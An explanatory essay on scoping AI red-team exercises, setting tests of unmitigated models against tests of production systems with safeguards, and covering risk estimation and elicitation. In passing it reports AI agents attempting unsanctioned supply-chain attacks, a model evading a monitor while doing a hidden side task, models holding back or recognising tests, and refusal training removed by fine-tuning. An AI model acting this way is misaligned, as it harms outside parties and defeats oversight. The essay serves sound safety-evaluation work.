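# Scoping AI red team exercises: unmitigated models and production systems with safeguards

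## What a red team can attack in an AI system

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with the owner's permission, to find out what harm the system could do or be made to do. Developers red team their own models before release, and some also bring in outsiders. OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

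What a team can find depends on its target: which version of the model it attacks, with which safeguards, and in what surroundings. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, from a trained-in refusal to the suspension of an account. Scoping an exercise mostly means settling the target before anyone starts. Attacking a model whose safeguards the developer has removed shows how dangerous the model would be without them, while attacking the live service shows whether the safeguards hold and whether anybody at the company notices the attack.

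### Red teaming, benchmarks and penetration tests

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. Red later stood for the Soviet Union in American Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. In cybersecurity, a red team exercise tests an organisation as much as its software. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the purpose is to see whether the organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack.

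AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" and for a while used it more narrowly. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to prompt eight language models into misbehaving, for instance by revealing a fake credit card number. Soon afterwards, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that an exercise made up only of prompts loses much of what the term meant in cybersecurity.

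The official US definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with AI developers. This is broad enough to cover both unmitigated models and production systems with safeguards, but it doesn't specify what to attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by companies. They differed in their goals, in the testers' access and time, and in how much the organisers published afterwards.

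A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, both the same for every model. A red team adapts its attacks to what the system does, which is why, according to *Reality Check* (2025), red teaming can simulate real use and check existing safeguards in a way that static benchmarks can't. But this also makes its scores much less meaningful. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), of the AI data company Scale AI, illustrate this in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. A tester who makes one successful attack and stops will report a failure rate of 100 percent. If the same tester had also made 99 failed attempts, the rate would be 1 percent, even though the model's weaknesses would be the same. Automated attack methods have made the two kinds of test harder to distinguish, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes. One rough way to tell them apart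 is to ask whether the attacker, human or automated, can respond to failure by trying something different.

An AI red team differs from a penetration test more in the direction of the harm it considers than in its methods. In a penetration test, according to the definitions collected in NIST's glossary, assessors try to get around a system's security features, usually under agreed constraints. The concern is what outsiders could do to the system. An AI red team also has to consider what the system could do to people outside it. A chatbot that gives a user workable instructions for making a poison has done harm even if every password and firewall worked as designed.

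Still, AI red teaming and conventional cybersecurity red teaming overlap in practice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating the first as a branch of the second because attackers exploit the weakest link in a system, whether or not it involves AI. For example, someone who steals a model by ordinary hacking doesn't need to manipulate it with prompts.

### Model, product and system

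Wang and colleagues distinguish between models, products and systems, which people often confuse. A model is a neural network trained to perform some behaviour. A product is an application that uses the model for some purpose. A system is the product as actually deployed, including the monitoring, the engineering staff and the users. In its summary of the paper, Scale AI gives the example of a university student using an educational app built on a model like ChatGPT. The app is the product, and the student is part of the system.

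OpenAI uses "system" more narrowly. Ahmad and colleagues define a system as one or more models joined to data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces, which leaves out staff and users. A red team could thoroughly test a system defined this way without learning whether anyone reads the alerts. The wider sense suits scoping better because the planner must then say whether staff and users are in scope.

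Safety at one level doesn't guarantee safety at the next. A model that is harmless in conversation can become dangerous once a product connects it to a payment service or lets it run code.

### A harmful request on its way through an assistant

A hypothetical but ordinary AI office assistant runs on a large language model, searches company files, browses the web and sends email. A user asks it to write and send an email, in the finance director's name, that asks colleagues for their passwords.

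The software first joins the request to the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the product's builder. These might tell the model never to write in another person's name. Such an instruction is a fairly weak safeguard because it is just more text for the model to read alongside the user's. Next, an input classifier, which is a separate model, screens the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to recognise and refuse harmful requests. A block by the classifier and a refusal by the model can look identical to the user. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) count both as refusal, but distinguish refusal trained into the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from refusal by software around the model. Someone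 who stole a copy of the weights would therefore not have the classifier.

If the model complies, an output classifier screens the draft. When the assistant then tries to send it, ordinary code enforces the assistant's tool permissions. The code may let the assistant save drafts but not send them, or it may require the user to click to approve. Requiring approval would not help here, because the user is the attacker. A rule against sending under another person's name would stop the message even if the user had completely persuaded the model.

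The remaining layers are slower. Account monitoring looks for patterns across a whole conversation or a user's history, which can expose a plan whose separate steps all looked harmless. Staff review what the monitoring flags, suspend the account and patch the gap. Wang and colleagues argue that these slow layers can contain a large share of misuse, because much of it takes many requests and a small group of users may be behind most of it. They make an exception for harms where a single answer could be catastrophic. The password email falls between these cases, because suspending the account the next morning may well prevent the next fifty thefts even though it's too late to stop the first.

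A planner who judges protection by the number of safeguards can overestimate it. If the classifier and the model's own refusals catch and miss the same requests, the second safeguard may add nothing. Wang and colleagues want testers to try each safeguard both alone and within the full system, since a strong safeguard can hide another's weakness. They also want the red team to attack the monitoring itself by trying to complete a harmful task without setting off an alert.

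### The settings that make up a target

An unmitigated model is one tested with its refusals and filters removed as far as possible, and a production system is the live service that real users reach. Arranging red team targets on a single scale between the two is misleading, because several things change from one step to the next. Ahmad and colleagues come close to such a scale with four kinds of access: early models without mitigations, models with some, models with most, and the released service. Their sequence is sensible as a development timeline.

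Unmitigated models differ most clearly in capability. An early snapshot lacks safeguards, but it also lacks the later training that makes a model useful, so Ahmad and colleagues warn that it generally won't show the full extent of what the model could do. The snapshot's failure at a harmful task is therefore weak evidence that the finished model is safe. Bowen and colleagues want a model without safeguards to be at least as capable as the released one wherever refusals play no part. They note that the developer may have to make a "helpful-only" version specially, trained to carry out requests without refusing.

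It works better to treat the target as a set of separate settings:

- The model version, including any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).
- The safeguards in force, named one by one. A label like "without guardrails" isn't enough: Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had used it in cybersecurity tests for models that still refused requests.
- Where the target runs: in a sealed environment, on a staging system (a copy of the live service, kept apart from real users and data) or in production.
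- The tools and networks within reach. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list tool integrations and prompting among the things on which a frontier system's capabilities depend, so this setting can change what the same weights are able to do.
- What the testers know and hold, from an ordinary user account up to the source code and the weights. Wang and colleagues would assume that an attacker with the weights can retrain the model, and that an attacker on the public service has a limited number of tries before the developer patches the hole or bans the account.

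These settings combine fairly freely. The table shows five combinations.

| Target | What testers can learn | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off, sealed environment | What the model can do with the tools inside | Every safeguard, and any ability that needs the open internet |
| Safeguards off, internet access | What the model can do with real sites and services in reach | Every safeguard; the test itself could harm outsiders |
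| Refusal training on, all else off, sealed environment | How much the refusals achieve alone | The other layers, and how they work together |
| Safeguards on, staging | Whether refusals, classifiers and permissions hold | Anything the copy lacks, often including the staff who would respond |
| Safeguards on, production | Whether the whole service, people included, stops the attack | What the model could do for an attacker who got through |

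The second row doesn't fit on a single scale because it combines the least protected model with the most exposed environment. A planner who assumes that unmitigated models are only run in a lab could approve this combination without noticing.

### Inherent and residual risk

Ziosi and colleagues follow a safety standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards. The term comes from corporate risk management, and NIST's glossary defines it in that context as the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management" to alter its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards working as they do in practice.

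Some invented numbers show how these relate to capability. Say that people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a year, and that in one attempt out of ten the model's help would be good enough to cause real harm if nothing blocked it. The inherent risk is then 100 harmful events a year, multiplied by how bad each one is. If 5 percent of attempts get past every safeguard in time to do damage, the residual risk is 5 events:

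inherent risk = attempts × share the model could carry through × severity

residual risk = inherent risk × share that gets past the safeguards

A capability test helps estimate only the one-in-ten figure. It doesn't measure how many people would try or how bad the outcome would be, so it isn't enough to estimate even inherent risk. An attack on the protected service helps estimate the 5 percent figure, which isn't residual risk either. Bowen and colleagues point out that a model with weak refusals may still be safe to release if it has no dangerous capabilities.

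The multiplication is also too simple. Skilled attackers are probably better both at getting past safeguards and at using what they obtain, so the attempts that get through are more dangerous than average and 5 is likely an underestimate. However, bans may reduce the number of attempts, which would lower the figure.

Red teaming therefore provides some of the inputs to a risk estimate, and other people must provide the rest. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes assessing residual risk from tests of how well safeguards work, together with expert estimates of "other parameters". Someone must then decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. In the engineering tradition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on, a named risk owner either accepts it or spends more on reducing it.

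### Harm a user seeks and harm an agent causes unasked

Red teams look for harm that a user wants, such as the password email, and for harm that nobody requested. Ahmad and colleagues report a case of each. Testers found a way past the defences meant to stop DALL-E from producing sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice.

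Harm that the user didn't ask for matters more once the model is an agent, which takes actions through tools over many steps. Suppose an honest user tells the office assistant to chase unpaid invoices, and it attaches one customer's confidential file to a message for another. The input classifier had nothing to catch, and the model had no reason to refuse. Reading the file and sending an email may each look harmless alone. Tool permissions, or monitoring that follows the whole sequence of actions, could still have prevented the harm. In a mixed case, the user is innocent but an outsider attacks by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

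To study harm that users seek, testers act as malicious users and pressure the model to cause it. To study harm that nobody requested, they give an agent an ordinary task, leave it room to go wrong, and watch what it does. Pressure can spoil this second kind of test. Wang and colleagues warn that a model under unrealistic threats may infer that it is in an exercise and play along.

The choice of model version also depends on the kind of harm being tested. A helpful-only model, which has been trained not to refuse requests, is the natural target for measuring what a malicious user could obtain. It may be a poor target for testing whether a model causes harm that nobody requested, because the training that removed its refusals may also have changed how it behaves when acting on its own. The version intended for release is probably a better target for that test, with its tool permissions loosened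 inside a sealed environment.

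## Choosing the target from the question to be answered

A red team exercise is worth running if the result could change a decision, so it makes sense to write the decision down first. A developer may be deciding whether to publish a model's weights, whether to offer the model only through an API (which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), how heavily to guard the weights, or whether an agent may send email without asking. These decisions depend on different facts. For instance, the quality of the developer's filters matters a great deal for an API but is irrelevant to published weights, which come without them.

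The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends much the same starting point for testing safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to turn each usage rule into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. It also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind.

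The choice of attacker can change the answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model poses very different risks depending on whether it is used by a novice or by a state programme that already has laboratories and staff. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) specifies a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A planner can use a description this specific to work out what access, tools and time the red team needs.

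### Which target answers which question

In the table, a success means that the harmful result occurred. In the last row, nobody attacks the agent, so a success means that it went beyond its task.

| Question | Suitable target | What a success would and wouldn't prove | What a failure would and wouldn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights? | An unmitigated model, at least as capable as the release version, with an attacker's likely tools, in a sealed environment | The model can do the task under these conditions. An attacker might still be unable to reach that ability through the live service, or to complete the other steps to real harm. | This team couldn't get the model to do it. Better prompts, tools or a bigger budget might. |
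| How easily could someone steal the weights? | The developer's own networks, storage and staff | A route to the weights exists. What a thief could do with them remains unknown. | Theft would take more than this team's effort. A better-funded intruder or an insider might manage it. |
| Do the safeguards block determined misuse? | The release version with every safeguard on, in staging or production | A way through exists, at a known cost in effort. The answers obtained may or may not be dangerous. | The safeguards held against this team for this long. New methods may defeat them, and the model underneath may be dangerous. |
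| Would the operator notice and respond? | The production system, with the usual staff on duty | Monitoring or response failed on this occasion. The amount of harm that would follow remains unknown. | Staff caught this attack. They might miss a quieter one, or act too late to prevent a fast one. |
| Does an agent stay within its task? | The release version on an ordinary task, in a simulated or sealed environment, with blocking safeguards off | The agent will attempt forbidden actions. The live safeguards might still stop them. | The agent behaved in these scenarios. It might not in a longer task, or in one that it takes to be real. |

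A recent AISI test belongs in the top row. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the safeguards on several OpenAI models and had them attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

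This is strong evidence about what the models can do, and it bears directly on how carefully OpenAI should guard their weights. It isn't evidence that an ordinary customer could get the same help, because the safeguards were off. The simulated company also had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

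Outside cybersecurity, the gap between a successful test and actual harm can be wider. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people could complete the multistage laboratory work. A planner can't use a written test to determine whether a model helps people do that work.

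People can also use a test from one row of the table to draw a conclusion about another. In August 2026 AISI found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) during a cyber evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI's follow-up experiments examined why the model acted as it did and did not test this claim, which may well be true. To check it, a red team would need to attack a system with Anthropic's monitoring running and see whether anyone stepped in.

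For the agent question, choosing which safeguards to switch off takes some care. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could affect real people. AISI also turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks. If it had left them on, a low count of attacks could have been due to either the agent's good behavior or the classifiers' blocking. With them off, AISI found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Finding out how many of those attempts the classifiers would have caught requires a second run with the classifiers on.

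### The argument for testing with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, argued in March 2025 that developers should test every frontier model with and without safeguards and report both results, because attackers can get around safeguards in several ways. They can use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They can also misuse a fine-tuning service, through which customers retrain a model for their own purposes, or steal the weights, perhaps with an insider's help. A test of the unmitigated model estimates what such an attacker would gain, and a test of the protected model estimates what people can get while the safeguards are in place.

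Either result is ambiguous without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request could be harmless underneath, or it could be one leaked file away from disaster. A model with weak refusals, likewise, may be dangerous or harmless. Bowen and colleagues therefore combine the two results into four cases:

| Unmitigated model | Refusal with safeguards | API access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
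| No dangerous capability found | Strong | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| No dangerous capability found | Weak | May be safe, but the developer should strengthen safeguards before releasing a more capable model | May be safe, for the same reason |
| Dangerous capability | Strong | May be safe with restrictions; a fine-tuning service needs highly reliable safeguards first | Unsafe; the developer should also protect the weights from theft |
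| Dangerous capability | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

If attackers have a model's weights, the strength of its refusals makes almost no difference, because they can train the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues showed that this can be done with little loss of capability. After a small amount of fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused 6 percent of a standard set of harmful requests, down from 85 percent, while its score on a multiple-choice chemistry test stayed at 64 percent. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore spend most of the red-teaming budget on the unmitigated model. For a model offered through an API, results from both the unmitigated model and the production system matter.

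The four cases are a useful simplification, but "dangerous" and "strong" are matters of degree, and somebody has to set a threshold for each. The table also leaves out account bans and human review.

### Why both kinds of test give lower bounds

A red team tries some of the ways to get harm out of a target, and other people may know better ones. For any given target:

most harm the red team obtained ≤ most harm anyone could obtain

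A successful attack proves that attackers can do at least that much, but a failed one leaves the upper limit unknown. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat both kinds of evaluation as lower bounds, and want decision makers to leave a margin for whatever the testers missed.

With an unmitigated model, the shortfall comes from incomplete elicitation, which means testers haven't drawn out the model's best performance. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power during a test changes both an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Even the Zero Energy result was probably not the models' best, since AISI thought better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on it.

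Tests of a protected model fall short because they miss attacks that nobody has tried yet. Clymer and colleagues note that far more people can look for weaknesses in the safeguards after release, and that those who find one may share it with people who have worse intentions. So the safeguards can become less effective even if the developer changes nothing.

A test can also overstate the danger. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, warns that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests don't confirm. A professional red team may also be far more skilled than the people who would misuse the model. The bound is best understood as a limit on what someone could get out of the target. The resulting harm could be greater or less than the test suggests.

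Testers can partly compensate for the attacks they miss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Clymer and colleagues go further and try to estimate risk cautiously, erring on the high side. They can attempt this because the attacker they consider is a novice. If the red team is more competent than a typical novice, has at least the same resources and earns large sums for succeeding, novices probably won't do better. But this argument depends on expert judgement about who the attackers are, and on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. It wouldn't hold if the attacker were an intelligence agency.

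### The FAR.AI case study

Bowen and colleagues demonstrated their method on four models from 2024: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the method works and how easily its conclusions can change.

One study estimated models' capability using about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge that could contribute to weapons. The models almost never refused these questions because the wording is bland. To measure refusal, the study used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what an attacker might ask, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

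o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three complied with 10 to 15 percent.

Suppose that accuracy above 60 percent is unacceptable. GPT-4o would then be dangerously capable with weak refusals, and OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards before any deployment. o1 is equally capable but refuses well, so it might be safe behind an API as long as nobody steals the weights. Claude and Gemini score below 60 percent and might be safe even with open weights.

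If the acceptable limit is instead 80 percent, all four models pass on capability, and o1 joins Claude and Gemini among the models with no dangerous capability and strong refusal. GPT-4o might then be suitable for release, with its weak refusals only a warning about future models, even though the same measurements supported withholding it under the previous limit.

The test results can't show whether the limit should be 60 or 80 percent. To choose between them, someone would have to establish how a score relates to what a particular attacker could do, and the authors didn't claim to have done so. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a later summary by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), calls both the 60 percent limit and a 20 percent limit for compliance arbitrary, and says that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation.

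A more basic weakness is that the study had no unmitigated versions of the four models, which companies generally keep private. It used the released models' answers to inoffensive questions as a proxy. The Llama experiment gives this proxy some support, since removing refusals hardly changed the multiple-choice scores. But a model can answer exam questions correctly without being much help to someone making a weapon. Its score could also understate what it can do with the right tools.

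The refusal results rest on only 39 questions, so a measured compliance rate of 15 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 26 percent, if the questions are treated as independent trials. A model measured at 15 percent could therefore be above or below the 20 percent limit, although GPT-4o, at 50 percent, is clearly above it. The models also received the requests without a sustained attempt to defeat their safeguards, so "strong refusal" here means little more than refusing when asked. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic researchers raised a similar concern much later, in November 2026, when they argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

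### Whether one kind of test is enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that testing exists to support such a case and can stop once it has done so. A developer could show either that the unmitigated model lacks dangerous capabilities (an inability argument) or that the safeguards reliably prevent their use. On this view, doing both wastes money.

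Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also inform strategy. Refusal rates on a harmless model are an early indication of whether the safeguards will be good enough for a more dangerous successor. Even if the safeguards are good, a developer needs results from the unmitigated model to prepare for their failure.

I​t seems to me that this reply mostly concedes the objection where an inability argument succeeds.

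If a model can't help with a chemical weapon, testing whether it refuses to help adds nothing to the safety of the current release, though it may help in planning the next one. However, *Safety Cases* (2024) defines inability strictly, as being too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. The model must also keep failing the relevant tasks after developers fine-tune it to do them.

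The objection is weaker where a developer relies on safeguards alone, because it is hard to judge how good they must be without knowing what they hold back. Clymer and colleagues make the dependence explicit. They estimate yearly risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Tests of the unmitigated model supply p(t) for an attacker who faces no safeguards. Tests of the safeguards then show how much extra time the attacker needs to reach the same chance.

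Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and can make 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker has all the answers on day 80, and anyone who gives up sooner never gets them all. A test of the safeguards measures the 60-day delay, but it doesn't measure the attacker's chance of success once they have the answers, which could be one in two or one in a million.

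Developers can also use the unmitigated result to help estimate how quickly they must react if the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on practically any request, and assume that the assistant then behaves like its unmitigated version. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who can respond within one month has enough time. The figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the underlying model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

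A developer could skip the capability test by assuming the model is dangerous and protecting it accordingly. One consideration in Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is whether safeguards bring risk substantially below that of an unprotected model at a defined capability level. The developer could use an assumed level as that baseline, but only if the real model is no more capable than assumed. A safeguard argument also needs evidence that tests of the live service can't provide. For instance, one example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the premise that nobody will steal the weights, which such tests can't establish.

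Inability arguments are becoming harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and that later ones mostly couldn't, because models would cross dangerous thresholds. After Zero Energy, a developer would struggle to argue that the strongest models have no dangerous cyber capabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that many objections that would defeat a case based only on inability matter less when the case also relies on safeguards. One such objection is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. One kind of test can therefore be enough for a clearly weak model, but generally not for the most capable ones.

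### An order of work for a limited budget

For harms that require unusual capability, it makes sense to start with inexpensive tests of the unmitigated model. NIST suggests using automated or other inexpensive tests to look for signs that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, then more precise and expensive tests if the results are unclear or worrying.

A negative result justifies less safeguard testing when the model falls well short of the danger level, the tested version didn't refuse, and the testers tried seriously to elicit the capability with at least the resources of the expected attacker. This applies only to the harm they tested. A basic check of the refusals is still worthwhile if a more capable model is coming, since safeguards take time to improve.

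In other circumstances a negative result is a poor reason to cut back:

- The harm takes little capability. Almost any language model can write the email asking colleagues for their passwords, so the safeguards and the staff behind them deserve the money from the start.
- The score was close to the danger level, or was still rising when the testers ran out of time or computing power.
- The product will give the model tools that it lacked in the test.
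- The concern is harm that nobody requests. An agent needs no expertise in weapons to send a confidential file to the wrong customer.
- The model may have recognised the test and held back.
- The result is out of date. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* list developments that can affect capabilities after a test, including a new fine-tuning service, new software for running agents and new elicitation methods.

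If the unmitigated model proves dangerous, the next step depends on how the developer plans to release it. If theweights will be open, the developer can stop testing, because no test of refusals will make publication safe. If the model will be offered through an API, most of the remaining money should go to attacking the safeguards, and some to checking how well the developer protects the weights.

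How much effort to put into testing the operator's response depends on how quickly the harm could happen, since bans and patches only help against attacks that take time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet cover fast harms, because the developer probably couldn't respond before the damage was done.

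## Testing a model without its safeguards

To find out what a model could do for an attacker, a developer needs a version that will comply with harmful requests. The developer can use a snapshot saved before safety training, train a helpful-only version, or turn off the classifiers around the release model. People call all three "unmitigated", but they leave different safeguards in place and may differ from the released model in ability. If the remaining safeguards block harmful requests, or the tested version is less capable than the released one, a dangerous model can look safe.

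### Where the unmitigated model comes from

Developers save snapshots throughout training, so getting an early one takes almost no extra work. It has had no safety training, although it may still refuse some requests, probably because the text it learned from contains many refusals. Ahmad and colleagues warned of a bigger problem, which is that an early snapshot has also missed the later training that makes a model useful. A low score therefore proves little about the finished model, but a high score is a warning because the finished model will probably do at least as well.

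A helpful-only version is probably the closest match to what someone who stole the weights could make. But the developer may have built this version from an earlier snapshot than the one it releases, and the training that removes refusals can damage the model or leave some refusals in place.

Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as capable as the released one and refuses just as often. It is therefore a good target for testing tasks that the model treats as harmless, but a poor one for requests it was trained to refuse.

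Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights offered with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers that react to topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 comes without the relevant classifiers, and only vetted partners can use it. Mythos 5 has still had safety training, so Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version for much of its chemical and biological testing.

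### Separating refusals from failures

Suppose that a model refuses a share r of the tasks and succeeds at a share s of the rest. If refusals count as failures, then

raw score = (1 − r) × s

which is lower than s whenever the model refuses anything. Say that it refuses 40 tasks out of 100 and completes 45 of the other 60. The raw score is 45 percent, but the model succeeded at 75 percent of the tasks it attempted. With a danger threshold of 60 percent, the choice between these figures decides the result.

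Dividing the raw score by (1 − r) gives s, but s describes the whole test only if the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused, which may well be harder than the rest. Without that assumption, the true score could be anywhere from 45 percent, if the model would have failed all 40 refused tasks, to 85 percent, if it would have completed them all. When the range is this wide, it's better to find a more compliant version and rerun the 40 tasks than to rely on the correction. Either way, testers should report the refusal rate next to both scores.

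A refusal rate that looks negligible on single questions can ruin a test of an agent on long tasks, because one refusal can end the run. If the agent has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing at each of 50 steps, only 36 percent of runs will reach the end without a refusal.

A model can also hold back without openly refusing, for instance by giving a vague or incomplete answer, and the formula doesn't catch this. Testers can look for it by reading the model's reasoning and comparing its results with those on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

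A small fraction of refusals can matter when the score is close to the threshold. On one long virology task, the model scored 0.77, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. If refusals had lost the model 5 percent of the available credit, the corrected score would be 0.81. Anthropic's explanation, which may be right, is that the answers were shorter than an older model's and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. The decision didn't depend on this score, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

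Bowen and colleagues criticised the cybersecurity tests that Meta ran on its Llama 3 models and labelled "without guardrails". In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) used "guardrails" to mean the separate filters that Meta published with the models, such as the classifier Llama Guard 3. Without these filters, the models still had their refusal training. When asked for help with cyberattacks, they refused about as often as competing models, and more often when the request was severe. When asked to run malicious code, the largest model, Llama 3 405B, complied 1 percent of the time.

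These two tests were meant to measure compliance, so the refusals were a legitimate result. But a reader could easily take the 1 percent as a measure of what the model can do without safeguards. The confusion is worse because Wan and colleagues also described their hacking tests as "without guardrail mitigations" and ran them on what they called an "unmoderated" model. For phishing, they used a helpful-only version, explaining that they didn't want to confuse the model's ability with the effect of its safety training.

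### Checks before trusting a low score

Besides counting refusals, testers should rule out several more ordinary explanations for a low score:

- A different model may have answered. In Anthropic's apps, requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who meant to test Mythos 5 but had access to Fable 5 could end up measuring Opus 4.8, so the logs need to record which model produced each answer.
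- Removing the refusals may have damaged the model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared two ways of doing this. One typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although multiple-choice scores hardly changed. The other had little effect on either. Testers should therefore compare the unmitigated and release versions on harmless questions that need a written answer.
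- The tools may have failed. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that tool errors had affected some of its earlier biology results for Opus 4.8. The corrected scores were only slightly different, but Anthropic hadn't known about the errors when it first published.
- The marking may be wrong. Wan and colleagues used language models as judges, and in their test of autonomous hacking one judge credited successes that hadn't happened. Marking can presumably err in the other direction too, so somebody should read a sample of the failures.

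A team can act on a high score before fixing all of this. If a model can already do something dangerous while it is damaged and still refuses some requests, fixing the test will probably raise the score.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model that never refuses may still perform far below its best, so a score means little without a description of how the model's capabilities were elicited. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends fixing the main conditions in advance: supporting software, computing power, any fine-tuning, participants' familiarity with the model and their chances to learn through repeated use.

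#### Tools and prompts

Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 and two competing models attack a Windows server in 85 runs. Each run used a single agent with a fairly plain prompt and lasted 100 rounds of commands. Every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed, and the researchers judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low. They acknowledged that other researchers had used better agent software to improve results on an earlier version of the benchmark by up to 20 times. The test is therefore decent evidence of what Llama 3 can do in a simple setup, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for someone who builds good tools.

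Prompts can matter just as much. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. With the standard prompt it almost never succeeded, so an exercise limited to that prompt would have reported a success rate near zero. An automated search then found a prompt that raised the rate to 9.2 percent. Extra training also raised it, but by less.

#### Attempts

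If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

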